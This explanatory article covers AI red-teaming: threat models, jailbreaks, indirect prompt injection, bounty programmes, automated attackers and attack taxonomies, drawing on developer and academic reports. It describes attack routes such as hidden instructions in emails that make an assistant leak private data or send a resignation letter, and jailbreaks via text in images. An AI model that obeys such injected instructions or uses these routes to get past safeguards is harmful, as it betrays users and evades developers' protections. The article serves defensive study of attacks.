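# How Red-Teaming Expands What AI Developers Know About Attacks on Their Systems

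## What red-teaming is and what a developer knows when it starts

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The attackers, called the red team, may be employees, outside experts or other AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all red-team their own AI models, and each starts with some idea of which attacks to expect. The exercise tests those expectations and, when it goes well, reveals attacks the developer had not expected.

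The name comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), in 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop exercise in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. After the intelligence failures around the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, the US Army also began teaching officers to red-team plans by challenging their own side's assumptions.

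Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary security holes and for ways to make older machine-learning models misread their input. Its job grew as models gained new abilities, images and audio gave attackers more ways in, and developers began to build agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions for a user. By October 2024 the team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products, too many to test by hand, and had written software to automate part of the work. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024). By July 2026 the company had trained a model solely to attack its other models, according to *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026).

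### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers layer several because none is reliable alone. When someone asks a well-guarded chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, the request may first go to a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks requests that look harmful. If the request gets through, the chatbot itself has been trained to refuse it. A second classifier checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes and an attack has to find a way through all of them.

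A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a play. Most jailbreaks work on only some questions. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers fear universal jailbreaks more because a novice attempting something as complicated as a weapon needs correct, detailed help at one step after another and has no way to check the answers.

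Studies differ on how much counts as "most". Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on the "vast majority" of queries, and they set their red-teamers ten questions. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses "majority" and eight questions. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. So a developer's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak means little unless the reader knows how many questions there were and how detailed the answers had to be.

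In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user does nothing wrong and is usually the victim. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this *indirect* prompt injection and treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct injection, where the user supplies the malicious text. Indirect injection works because current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which they should obey, from data, which they should only read.

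An attack route is a repeatable way to get an outcome the developer means to prevent, using a particular entry point and technique. For example, a stranger sends an email (the entry point) containing a hidden instruction (the technique), and the assistant forwards private messages to the stranger (the outcome). Hiding the instruction in a calendar invitation instead is a different route with the same technique, and a filter that scans only emails will miss it.

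A threat model is the developer's account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and where they can enter the system. In the email case, the attacker might be an outsider who wants the user's private messages and can send the user mail but can't see the inbox. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports a recommendation that developers of generative AI adopt formal threat modelling from cybersecurity because their red-teaming is still fragmented and lacks standard methods.

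### What is on the list and what is missing from it

When red-teaming starts, the possible routes into a system fall into three groups: known and tested, known but untested, and not yet imagined.

When a developer has tested a known attack route, it has measured how often the attack succeeds, but the route may still be open. OpenAI reports that a class of attack it calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" succeeded in more than 95% of attempts against GPT‑5.1 and fewer than 10% against GPT‑5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed. The measured rate also applies only to the versions of the attack that were tested. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacker made small changes.

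Known but untested routes are the ones a developer could name but has not yet tried. When Microsoft tested its Phi‑3.5 models for harmful output in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, Bullwinkel and colleagues left languages with less training text for later work. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most testing stays in English and that most AI experts never consider an attack by an insider. A developer with more time and the right people would leave fewer of these routes untested.

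Developers can identify an attack route nobody had imagined only after it has been found. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained against the agent in its Atlas browser. According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. A smaller case, in a footnote by Sharma and colleagues, is perhaps more instructive. A red-teamer testing their classifiers seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text. The error was in the code that acted on the classifier's output, which let up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) reach the user after the text was flagged.

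The groups are less distinct than their labels suggest. Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported two classes of attack that got past that generation of classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter harmful information through a longer text, and output obfuscation attacks disguise the model's answer. Output obfuscation sounds a lot like the coded communication Anthropic had already trained against, so the company seems to have known the general idea but not the versions that worked.

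A developer also cannot complete the list of possible attacks by thinking harder. Shi and colleagues call enumerating them all intractable and conclude that nobody can claim a model is truly robust.

### A threat model for an assistant that reads email

Shi and colleagues wrote a threat model for Gemini in roughly the position of an assistant that can browse the web and read its user's email. The user asks for a summary of unread mail, and the assistant fetches the messages, including one from an attacker. The attacker wants the assistant to issue a command that sends private data to the outside. The attacker cannot write the user's request but may be able to guess it, and does not know the private data in advance. While preparing the message, the attacker can try drafts on the model and see its output. In a stronger version of the threat model, the attacker can also see or estimate the probability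 the model assigned to each output.

They then state the attacker's aim as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

x* = arg max over x of E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ]

Here u is the user's request, d the private data, x the text the attacker plants, and M(u, d, x) the model's output when it reads all three. A is a grader that returns 1 if the output contains the attacker's command with the private data in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the requests and private data the attacker might meet, so the best planted text, x*, is the one that works across the most inboxes. Shi and colleagues worry most about this case because one attack that takes little effort can then hit many users at once. The attacker can't access real inboxes, so the attacker, or the tester playing the attacker, practises on invented ones.

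A definition this exact makes tests repeatable, but attacks that cause only other kinds of harm count as failures. In OpenAI's published Atlas demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. No private data went to the attacker, so the grader above would record a failed attack. Shi and colleagues cover other harms in their full evaluation, including unwanted financial transactions, but someone has to think of each harm and write a grader for it.

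The table shows a plausible first draft for the email assistant alongside things that draft could easily omit. Most of the omissions come from the Google, OpenAI and Microsoft accounts.

| Question | First draft | Easily left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who causes the harm? | A stranger who can email the user | The user; an ordinary person who sets off a failure by accident |
| What is the harm? | Private messages leave the inbox | Money sent, files deleted, messages sent in the user's name |
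| Where is the way in? | The body of an email | Attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts, any web page |
| What is under attack? | The language model | Old software around the model; the code that enforces a classifier's verdict |

The entry points are hard to list completely because a browsing agent reads whatever it comes across, and OpenAI calls this attack surface "effectively unbounded". The last row can be incomplete out of habit, because people who build language models tend to test language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing AI product that ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. A specially made file could exploit it to reach the service's internal resources, and testers would not have found this flaw by prompting the model.

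### How the threat model picks the first tests

No red team can try everything, so developers use a threat model to choose what it tests first. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI staff did this before outside testers arrived. They considered where early evaluations suggested the model had become more capable, where earlier models had broken content policy, and how people were likely to use the product. Ideally, each area of testing then gets a starting hypothesis in the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Internal teams choose the initial areas because they have seen the early results, and external red-teamers can narrow or widen the scope later.

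The goals of a red-teaming campaign determine whom the developer invites to take part. For GPT‑4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it focused more on misleading images and biased depictions. The goals also determine whether testers get a version of the model with or without its safeguards, and how restrictive their instructions are.

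The people who wrote the list also pick the people who will look for gaps in it. CSET (2025), a report on an AI testing workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that a developer's predictions about its model shape the team, the scenarios and the decisions that follow, and that testing can miss harms the developer did not anticipate. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by giving some testers open-ended instructions. In broad testing of the speech features of GPT‑4o, a 2024 model, red-teamers found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a newly discovered risk.

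An automated attacker still depends on a list that somebody wrote. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red on scenarios in which a threat model fixes what the attacker can control and what counts as success.

Microsoft's team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The team also skips attacks that a model is too weak to fall for. A small model that cannot read an encoding cannot obey instructions written in it, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste effort. When a more capable model replaces it, the developer can no longer assume that the skipped attacks would fail. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack.

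### The dispute over the word

People use "AI red-teaming" to mean different activities. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of attendees attacked eight language models, almost entirely by typing prompts, in a competition that the White House co-hosted. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* pointed out that this was more like stress-testing software than breaking into anything. CSET (2024) went back the next year and found that the term had widely become shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt. But most attendees with a security background still took it to mean hacking into a network.

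The prompt-only meaning leaves out a lot that an attacker might do. A thief who copies the model can run it without the developer's controls. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a weakness before any user enters a prompt. The prompt-only meaning also excludes AI systems that do not take language as input, and flaws like the one in the video product.

The security meaning of red-teaming also leaves out harm that involves no attacker. A chatbot may answer a distressed user badly, or an image generator may draw every secretary as a woman, even when every component works as designed. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore test as ordinary users as well as attackers. Testing only a model's answers is not enough either. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that never produces offensive text could still obey an injected instruction, because the model treats it as a legitimate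 request. In CSET's view, prompt testing and traditional security red-teaming cannot replace each other, since they assess different things and need different expertise.

Majumdar and colleagues see red-teaming as a way of questioning a plan. They think a team that first sees the system after it is built has missed the chance to ask whether anyone should build it, or what it must never do. Others worry about later testing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated red-teaming now blurs into benchmarking, where testers run a fixed set of questions and compare scores. A fixed set can track attacks the developer already knows about, but someone still has to look for attacks it doesn't include.

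## How red-teamers find routes the developer had not listed

Developers look for unlisted attacks by letting experts explore, recombining known techniques, generating attacks automatically, paying strangers to try to break the system, and inviting outside institutes to test it. The results depend heavily on what the developer gives the testers and what it tells them to do.

### Experts with room to explore

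At Microsoft, expert red-teamers get a working product, pick a harm to try to cause, and decide for themselves how to cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues write up each finding under the same headings: the system, the person the tester was imitating, the steps the tester took, the weakness that let the attack through, and the harm that followed. The red team's job ends there, and the product team designs the fix.

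One of the team's clearest finds came from testing a model that accepts an image along with text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the instructions appeared as writing inside the image. Bullwinkel and colleagues blame insufficient safety training. A developer whose list of attacks came from text-only chatbots could easily have missed this route.

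In another operation, the team examined how a persuasive model could help a scammer. They jailbroke a language model into accepting the task, then connected it to ready-made speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This created an automated caller that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Testing only the model's text would have missed most of the danger, which came from adding the speech software.

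Experts tend to miss problems outside their own field. Microsoft's team can use another AI model to judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but it found this method less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The team has had to bring in specialists to say whether an answer was dangerous. A red-teamer without that help could get a harmful answer and not recognise it.

### Weak points around the model

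Tools and agents give attackers more ways to attack a system than a chat window does. In one Microsoft operation, testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to send private user data out of the system. A chatbot with no tools would have had no functions to discover and no way to run the script.

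The testers wrote those injections by hand. Academic researchers often use gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internals to calculate how to alter a prompt so that the model gives the output the attacker wants. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial developers don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well and sometimes better. They also cite a study of phishing pages that had fooled a machine-learning detector with tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a company's logo.

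Some attacks bypass the model entirely. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe research on GPT‑4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from the lengths of the tokens in the traffic. Better refusal training would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in how the services sent their data. It also would not have fixed the outdated video software that Microsoft found in one of its products.

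This evidence comes from one company's products up to October 2024, and it probably reflects how weak the defences were. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that most models took little effort to jailbreak, so real attackers had little reason to try anything elaborate. Where a developer has put serious effort into one defence, as Anthropic has with its classifiers, a skilled person can need dozens of hours to get through it. An attacker then has more reason to look for a simple fault outside that defence.

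### Recombining what already works

A tester can also look for new routes by combining techniques others have found. Microsoft's free software framework, PyRIT, helps with this. The tester supplies an objective, and PyRIT provides stock prompts, converters that change a prompt's encoding, scripted attacks that span several messages, and scorers that rate the replies. Running many attempts also lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

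Anthropic used the same approach on classifiers it was preparing to release. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to create about 10,000 test cases. The classifiers blocked the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of them. Human red-teamers, including people in the company's bounty programme, still found several jailbreaks that worked, although most of these produced answers far worse than an unguarded model would give.

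So a score of 99.7% mostly measures how well Anthropic covers attacks close to the ones it knows. Recombination can produce untried pairings, but it can't add components missing from the library. Anthropic also dropped any transformation too complex for an unguarded model to follow, much as Microsoft skips attacks that require abilities the model lacks.

### Generating attacks automatically

Automated generators write new attacks and learn from the results. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a generator they built and ran against GPT‑OSS‑20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published.

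One automated red-teaming system starts with example attacks from vulnerability databases and research papers. A language model writes new prompts in six categories, which include leaking data, misusing tools and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The system changes each prompt's wording, sentence structure or context, tests it on the target and scores the response. It keeps prompts that score higher than the ones it already has or differ from them, and it stops when the budget runs out or new prompts add little.

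Left alone, a search like this can settle on one trick and produce endless variations of it. Wei and colleagues therefore require the prompts to differ from one another by a minimum amount. They also set a minimum for coverage, which they define like this:

C(A) = (1/k) × Σⱼ 1[ max over p in A of Vⱼ(p, M(p)) > τⱼ ]

A is the set of attack prompts, k is the number of categories, and M(p) is the model's response to prompt p. Vⱼ is the score for category j, and τⱼ is the score that counts as a failure. The bracketed term is 1 if at least one prompt in A causes a failure in category j, and 0 otherwise. C(A) is therefore the share of categories with at least one known failure.

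This is fairly weak coverage, because six successful prompts, one per category, would be enough for a perfect score no matter how many other failures remained in those categories. A failure outside the six categories does not raise the score.

Wei and colleagues compared attack methods using the same number of queries for each. They report 47 validated vulnerabilities for their own system, 23 for AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, 18 for template-based attacks and 12 for human experts. They count 12 of the 47 as new attack patterns. The comparison covers one fairly small model, and their automated detector was right 89% of the time. Equal query counts may also be a poor basis for comparing software with people, who usually run out of time before they run out of queries. Still, the result fits OpenAI's experience with its Atlas browser, where an automated attacker found strategies that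 the human red-teamers had not.

### Contests, bounties and outside institutes

Anthropic's first large human test of its classifiers was a bounty programme. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues count 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. The participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any jailbreaking technique. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten, which was the requirement for winning.

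The prototype refused too many harmless requests for a commercial product and needed a lot of extra computation. Refusing too much makes a system easier to defend, so the result was encouraging but did not show that a usable version would resist attacks.

Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, and this time some people succeeded. Anthropic reports that 339 participants got past the defences on the first question and four of them answered all eight. It estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

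Participants could not simply reuse a jailbreak from one question on the next. After getting answers to seven questions, they still spent at least three hours on the eighth. The sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader, which checked each answer against a list of details that a model without safeguards tends to give. A real attacker would have no such grader, so in this respect the contest was easier than an actual attack.

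The successful answers also tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model's. On the sixth question they scored 6.0 on average, against 9.6 for the unguarded model. On the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic also points out that participants moved on as soon as they passed. Some detail may be missing because they stopped there, and a determined attacker could perhaps have got more.

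Anthropic does not say in its report which of the successful methods were new to the company. The clearest surprise from the classifier testing was a coding error that let extra text through after a classifier had flagged it. Red-teaming also exposed reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks, which led Anthropic to redesign the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues had the new system red-teamed for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack produced answers to all eight target questions with detail comparable to an undefended model's.

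Anthropic runs a standing bounty programme that pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The payment rises with the number of questions the jailbreak works on and the quality of the answers it produces. The company also runs its slower monitoring classifiers on the bounty traffic to test whether they detect attacks that get past the main defences.

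These payments encourage people to look for universal jailbreaks, the attack Anthropic already worries about most. Someone who finds a way to get one dangerous answer, or to steal a trusted customer's login, may earn nothing, even though the finding is useful. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little help from the model, although it thinks these threats are less likely. If a jailbreak sells for more on the black market than Anthropic pays, its finder also has a reason not to report it, so the company watches for such sales.

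The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI tested versions of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe. These outside testers don't need a prize and can bring their own view of what is dangerous, so they are well placed to question the developer's threat model. But they depend on the developer for access, and their findings apply to the version they tested. Anthropic warns that its deployed classifiers may be less robust than those in the public challenge because they are smaller and have to block fewer harmless requests.

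The public may learn little about what outside testers found. Anthropic combines the results from its internal teams and external partners into a general finding that jailbreaks now take more time and skill, so readers can't tell whether the external partners found anything the internal teams had missed.

### Confirming one weakness and looking for another

After a red team finds a weakness, it must choose between testing that weakness again and looking for another. An experiment with AI attackers suggests that the best tester for one of these tasks may be a poor choice for the other.

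In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack a server with three planted weaknesses: a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with an easy password, and a file service that anyone could open. Each model made 100 attempts of up to 25 steps each. At each step, the model proposed a command, the test software ran it, and the model saw the result.

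The table shows the three models that Erdem ran at the same randomness setting. A "path" is the order in which a model moved between stages of the attack, such as scanning the server or attacking the web shop.

| Model | Attempts that broke into all three services | Different paths in 100 attempts | Attempts that reused a password found on the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 0 |
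| GPT‑4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 57 |

The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4, broke into all three services 61 times. Anthropic's overloaded servers cut short 39 of its attempts, and Erdem had accidentally run it at a higher randomness setting, so he leaves it out of the comparison of variety.

Gemini was the most reliable attacker but took the fewest different paths. As the last column shows, in about half of their attempts GPT‑4o-mini and Qwen found a password in the open file service and tried it on the remote login, although nothing in their instructions suggested this. Gemini never did. A developer who used only Gemini would have confirmed all three weaknesses but missed that one of them led to another.

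Erdem concludes that Gemini is suited to confirming known weaknesses and GPT‑4o-mini to finding as many routes as possible. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for this server, but the second is less certain. GPT‑4o-mini averaged 24 steps per attempt and Gemini 16, and a longer attempt has more chances to differ from the others. The test software also pushed models to the next stage when they got stuck. The models retained different amounts of their earlier work, which may explain some of the password results. Above all, Erdem had planted every weakness himself, so the experiment could not measure how well any model finds one that nobody knows about. The target was also an ordinary server, and the models were small or already dated, so their success rates don't indicate what current attackers can do.

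Red teams still have reason to use different testers, because confirming a weakness or checking a fix requires repeating the same attack under the same conditions. If the tester changes its approach each time, nobody can tell whether an attack failed because of the fix or because the tester did something else. The team also needs enough attempts to estimate how often the attack succeeds. Erdem recommends at least 30, which still leaves an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points either way when the true rate is near half. With 100 attempts, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points.

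An explorer doesn't need every attempt to succeed. If GPT‑4o-mini gets in 56% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.44³, or about 91%. That is higher than Gemini's rate for a single attempt, and the three attempts would probably take different paths. Running Gemini repeatedly would raise its chance of success even further, but it would more often repeat the same paths.

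### How the organisation narrows the search

Human red-teamers also work under managers and deadlines, and they are trying to break their colleagues' work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming for generative AI or work closely with it. Several described pressures that limited what they tried.

Sharing the list of expected attacks too early can put pressure on red-teamers to find new ones. Ren and colleagues argue that when the defence team reviews a taxonomy of attacks before testing starts, it strengthens the system against everything on the list. This helps the system, but the red team then finds less in the known categories, and managers push it to come up with something new. The red team may then skip old attacks that would still work. One interviewee recalled a manager saying that engineers would already have fixed any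 successful strategy documented online. Anthropic's experience with coded communication suggests that this assumption is risky.

This is the researchers' interpretation, and their example is one interviewee whose manager was talking about published attacks rather than a taxonomy. They also think taxonomies can help red-teamers compare and combine strategies and notice what they have left out. The harm seems to come from treating a listed attack as already solved.

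Access to information about how a model was built can have a similar effect. It helps red-teamers target likely weak points, but another interviewee thought it made them less creative, because they looked for bugs that followed from the training method and tried attacks the developer had already defended against. Teams with and without inside knowledge will probably find different things, which is a good reason to use both.

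Instructions can narrow the search much further. One interviewee belonged to a four-person team at a social media company that checked an AI comment-writer against a list of banned keywords. Each member had a share of the list, and their discussions stayed within it. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the system to produce them. Testers like these can report exactly how much of the list they have covered, but they have little reason to notice a harmful answer that contains none of the listed words.

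Who is on a red team also matters. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team was four part-time interns. Such junior staff may find it hard to insist that a senior colleague's design is broken. Adding experts helps only if their expertise fits the product. A company building an AI therapy app brought in psychologists, whose questionnaires worked well in a clinic but left some users confused or dissatisfied when an AI administered them. One company recruited unusually aggressive users to attack its system alongside the professionals, but few of the red-teamers interviewed had used any research on real users to decide what to look for.

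Even a good team can miss attacks if it has too little time. In Anthropic's public challenge, the fastest of the four winners needed an estimated 33 hours. If the company had given each participant only 30 hours, it would have recorded no universal jailbreaks and might have judged the same classifiers much more secure.

Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red-teaming started only after the product had been built, and in a few cases just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch, so managers have a reason to hope the red team finds nothing serious. One team testing a weather-prediction system got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. Managers first thought the team's fake disaster reports might make good social media promotion, but later ordered the attacks to stop. Another red-teamer said that by the fifth day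 of testing, his boss was hinting that the defenders ought to win.

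## How one successful attack becomes a known class

When a red-teamer gets a forbidden answer, the developer knows that one attack worked but often not why. To find out, its staff reproduce the attack, remove the parts that make no difference, try variations, and test it on other requests and models. They can then name the weakness that the attack exploits and add that weakness to the threat model.

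### From a report to a cause

A reported attack can be hard to reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a post from late 2024, explains that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and that further training can make a problem disappear and come back. When an attack fails for Google's staff, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter made one, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail 37% of the time, and the staff would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. A useful report therefore gives the exact model version, the whole conversation, and the number of successful and failed attempts.

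Once the attack works reliably enough to measure, the red team can take it apart. Suppose it has three components: A is an invented backstory, B disguises the request, and C asks for the answer in disguised form. The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The red team makes 100 attempts with each combination and gets these invented results:

| Components used | Successes in 100 attempts |
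| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 14 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 58 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

The attack almost never works without B. C does nothing on its own but raises the success rate from 12% to 58% when the team adds it to B. Probably B gets the request past the input classifier and C gets the answer past the output classifier, so C can help only if the request has already got through. A makes no visible difference. The team can't distinguish 58% from 60% with so few attempts, and would need about 750 attempts with each version to measure A's effect to within five percentage points.

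If the team had tested each component only on its own, it would have dismissed C. Removing one component at a time from the full attack avoids this mistake, because the rate falls to 14% without C and 2% without B. But if the attack contained a second disguise that worked as well as B, removing either one would change little, and the team might conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination solves both problems, but the number of tests doubles with each added component, from eight for three components to 1,024 for ten.

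The team can now drop A and replace B with other disguises. If many of them work, the input classifier probably has trouble with disguised requests in general. If only the original works, the classifier may have missed just that format. The team also tries the attack on other requests, since it may have depended on the wording of one question. If the attack works on another company's model as well, the two models probably share a weakness, and the other company needs to know.

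The explanation is a guess until the team tests its predictions. If disguise is the cause, the team should be able to invent a new disguise that works, and the attack should fail when the team decodes the request before passing it to the classifier.

B and C should then get separate entries in the threat model, because a better input classifier might stop B but leave C available to anyone who found another way in. Majumdar and colleagues add that red-teaming is only for show unless developers track each finding, decide how urgent it is, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused new problems.

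Anthropic went through some of these steps in public in June 2026. Amazon researchers had gotten its new model, Claude Fable 5, to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their findings and imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

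Anthropic ranks two kinds of jailbreak below universal ones. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, while minor ones get answers that the classifiers withhold only as a precaution. The company judged Amazon's finding to be minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

That figure covers "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". Anthropic does not explain in its announcement why the technique worked or how well the new classifier works against variations of it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the classifier stops a whole class of attacks or only that technique.

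### How large to make a class

An attack class should contain attacks that work for the same reason and that one defence might stop. If a developer draws its classes too narrowly, every new disguise for the same attack gets its own entry. The growing list makes the red team look productive, while engineers fix the same weakness again and again. If the classes are too broad, the developer may fix one part of a class and think it has dealt with the rest.

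In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract named attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. They found 6,366 mentions and merged duplicates to get 2,521 distinct attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known attack, appeared under 29 names across 376 papers.

Some categories were too broad. Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks into a taxonomy, a branching list of attack types, and 60 of these types each included at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, included 126. They recommend splitting it by how the attacker alters the image, for example by calculating tiny changes to the pixels or by adding written words. Software that reads the words in an image might catch added words but would probably miss the pixel changes.

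They group attacks by the defence that would stop them. They also separate attacks that make a model write something harmful from those that make it do something harmful. If a chatbot writes malicious code, a filter on its answers could block it. If an agent runs the code, the developer also needs to limit what the agent can do. A developer who filed both under "malware" could install the filter but fail to limit the agent.

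People applying this rule still disagree. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and chose the same combination of target and technique for 86%, but the same exact type for only 70%. In most disagreements over type, one expert had accepted the software's choice and the other wanted a more specific type.

### The audit of public benchmarks

Iyer and colleagues then used the taxonomy to check what public benchmarks test. The taxonomy has 507 attack types, of which 401 came from the papers. The other 106, including prompt injection through a calendar invitation, came from security writing and the researchers' own reasoning. They left out attacks on a model's training.

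They placed every type in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the technique. The goals are harmful output, an unauthorised action, stolen information, and a service too slow or expensive to use. Instructional attacks try to override the instructions the model should follow, persuasion manipulates the model as one might a person, and obfuscation disguises the text. The other three techniques are using images or audio, planting instructions in outside material, and exploiting the model's internal workings.

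Each number in the grid below stands for an attack type. H is HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and jailbreaks. I is InjecAgent and A is AgentDojo, which both test agents against indirect prompt injection.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
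| Unauthorised action | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The researchers placed HarmBench by reading its documentation, matching each of its 18 attack methods to a type in the taxonomy, and looking up that type's cell. They counted a cell as fully covered if a benchmark had at least five methods in it or a set of tests made for it, and as partly covered if the benchmark had one to four methods in it. InjecAgent and AgentDojo don't divide neatly into named methods, so the researchers placed InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases and AgentDojo's 629 by what the attacker was trying to achieve.

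The three benchmarks cover four of the 24 cells and partly cover two more. The researchers also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no cells. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks on model internals.

Two of the three main benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover the same two cells in Iyer and colleagues' grid, although the paper says that none of the three overlap. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two.

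About 80% of attack types fall in cells that some benchmark covers, so counting types instead of cells gives a very different result. The researchers prefer to count cells because the crowded ones reflect what academics like to study, which isn't necessarily what does the most damage. That is reasonable, but it gives a cell with one known attack type the same weight as a cell with 125. Both measures also treat a whole cell as covered even when a benchmark tests little of it. HarmBench, for example, has three methods in the instructional cell, which contains 78 types.

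### What an empty cell means

A zero in the grid means that the taxonomy has no attack type there, but this may only reflect how attacks were classified. Stealing information through indirect injection has a zero, although two of the benchmarks test it and Shi and colleagues built their threat model for Gemini around it. The taxonomy probably lists such attacks under unauthorised actions. The two experts disagreed about which of these two categories fit an attack that extracts documents.

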